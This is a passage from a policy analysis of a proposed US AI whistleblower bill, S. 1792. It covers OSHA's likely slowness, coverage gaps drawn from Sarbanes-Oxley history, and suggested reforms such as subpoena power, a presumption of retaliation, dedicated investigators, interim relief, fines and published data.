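Gitau and colleagues object to also requiring that the employer failed to respond appropriately to the danger. They argue that the employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could use even a cosmetic response as a defense. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the U.S. Senate bill protects information about conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is a violation. She wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate, but the investigator would still have to decide whether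 her belief that it was inadequate was reasonable. In the hypothetical case, the investigator would have to decide whether an expert could reasonably think the adjusted filter was still too weak, which is probably the hardest question the investigator would face.

OSHA may also be slow to produce guidance. In fiscal 2025 it published an interim rule for complaints under the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, and it planned to follow this the next year with a "desk aid", which explains to investigators how to apply the statute. By the end of fiscal 2023 it had already made 21 determinations under that law, three of them positive. If an AI law passed in 2027 and OSHA moved at the same pace, it would publish the rule around 2031 or 2032, after many early complainants had received their decisions.

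The parties in early cases would probably also dispute whom the law covers and which reports it protects. Researchers at independent evaluation organizations often test an AI company's models under an unpaid partnership. S. 1792 defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it may not protect these researchers if the AI company retaliates. An employee who reports a violation of California's AI safety law isn't reporting a federal violation, and would have to show a danger instead to be protected.

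SOX had similar gaps that took years to close. In 2010, two of its sponsors complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 SOX cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries that year, eight years after passing it, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered employees of contractors. The forecast uses SOX cases from after these corrections, so it may be too optimistic about the first few years of an AI law.

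The proposed Office of Civil Rights makes the forecast even less certain, because OSHA's past rates may not carry over to an office with different managers and priorities. More specialized investigators might do better, but only if the office's other duties left them enough time. Conn Maciel Carey noted that the department had published no guidance on how the office would operate differently from OSHA.

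### Which changes to the bill would help most

In the hypothetical case, the investigator's biggest problem is that the company holds the evidence. Congress could give the department the same subpoena power for AI complaints that it has under section 11(c). This would help employees who can't afford a lawsuit. It would also help a company whose records support its account, because the investigator could rely on complete records instead of a selection.

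Letting employees sue sooner would reduce delay. If the wait were 90 days, the hypothetical researcher could sue from June 30 instead of September 28. She would already have the company's written defense, so she and her lawyer could judge her chances better than on the day the company fired her. The company might also offer a better settlement if it faced an earlier lawsuit. An employee without a lawyer would gain much less, and OSHA might put less effort into complaints it expected to move to court.

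Gitau and colleagues propose a presumption of retaliation, which the employer could rebut, when an employer acts within 90 days of a protected report. The proposal is modeled on a California law. It addresses a problem found in Moberly's study of early SOX cases, where most workers whose claims depended only on causation lost because OSHA didn't accept that their report was even a contributing factor. Under the proposal, the researcher would have been presumed to meet that element because the company fired her 28 days after her first email. Nobody has counted how many of those SOX workers lost their jobs within 90 days of reporting, so the presumption's overall effect is hard to estimate. Employers could also avoid it by waiting more than 90 days to act.

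Dedicated staff would be cheap. Two investigators who each completed 20 complex cases a year could handle 40 AI complaints, slightly more than the most OSHA has docketed under the tax statute in a single year. At the program's fiscal 2026 budget of about $197,000 per employee, two investigators and a supervisor would cost roughly $600,000 a year. Congress would have to reserve the positions for this work. In a slow year, the team could take SOX cases too.

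Technical advisers would help only with the danger standard. An adviser should answer a narrow question, such as whether someone with the researcher's training could reasonably have thought the filter inadequate. If advisers decided whether the model was in fact dangerous, employees could lose protection for honest mistakes. OSHA's plan to require recorded interviews in all whistleblower investigations would make advisers more useful, because they could hear the employee's own explanation instead of relying on an investigator's notes.

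Interim reinstatement, as now designed, would reach almost nobody. Gitau and colleagues propose letting the government ask a court for temporary relief once it finds reasonable cause. S. 1792 presumably already allows OSHA to order preliminary reinstatement at that point. Both remedies depend on a finding that OSHA reaches in 1 to 3 percent of cases, often after many months. To help more people, the order would have to come earlier and require less evidence, for example just enough to show that the complaint isn't frivolous.

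AI companies would strongly object to taking back someone they had accused of leaking secrets. Congress could let them keep paying the employee and vesting her shares without giving her access to their models. Gitau and colleagues propose letting visa holders stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while the complaint is pending. The employee would need credible evidence that retaliation had put her immigration status at risk, but she wouldn't have to wait for OSHA to decide the case.

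They also propose fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. A fine that large would matter to an AI company, unlike most back pay awards. But the Labor Department would first have to establish a violation, so the fine would do little to correct a weak investigation. It might mainly encourage companies to settle early.

Published data would let Congress see whether any of this worked. OSHA's (2021) federal catalog entry for its whistleblower dataset lists public access as restricted and updates as quarterly, but it links to figures for fiscal 2023. For AI complaints, the Labor Department should publish how many it received, closed at intake and docketed, how long each stage took, and how many employees moved their cases to court. With perhaps 10 cases a year, detailed annual figures could reveal who had complained, so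 the department would have to combine settlement amounts over several years.
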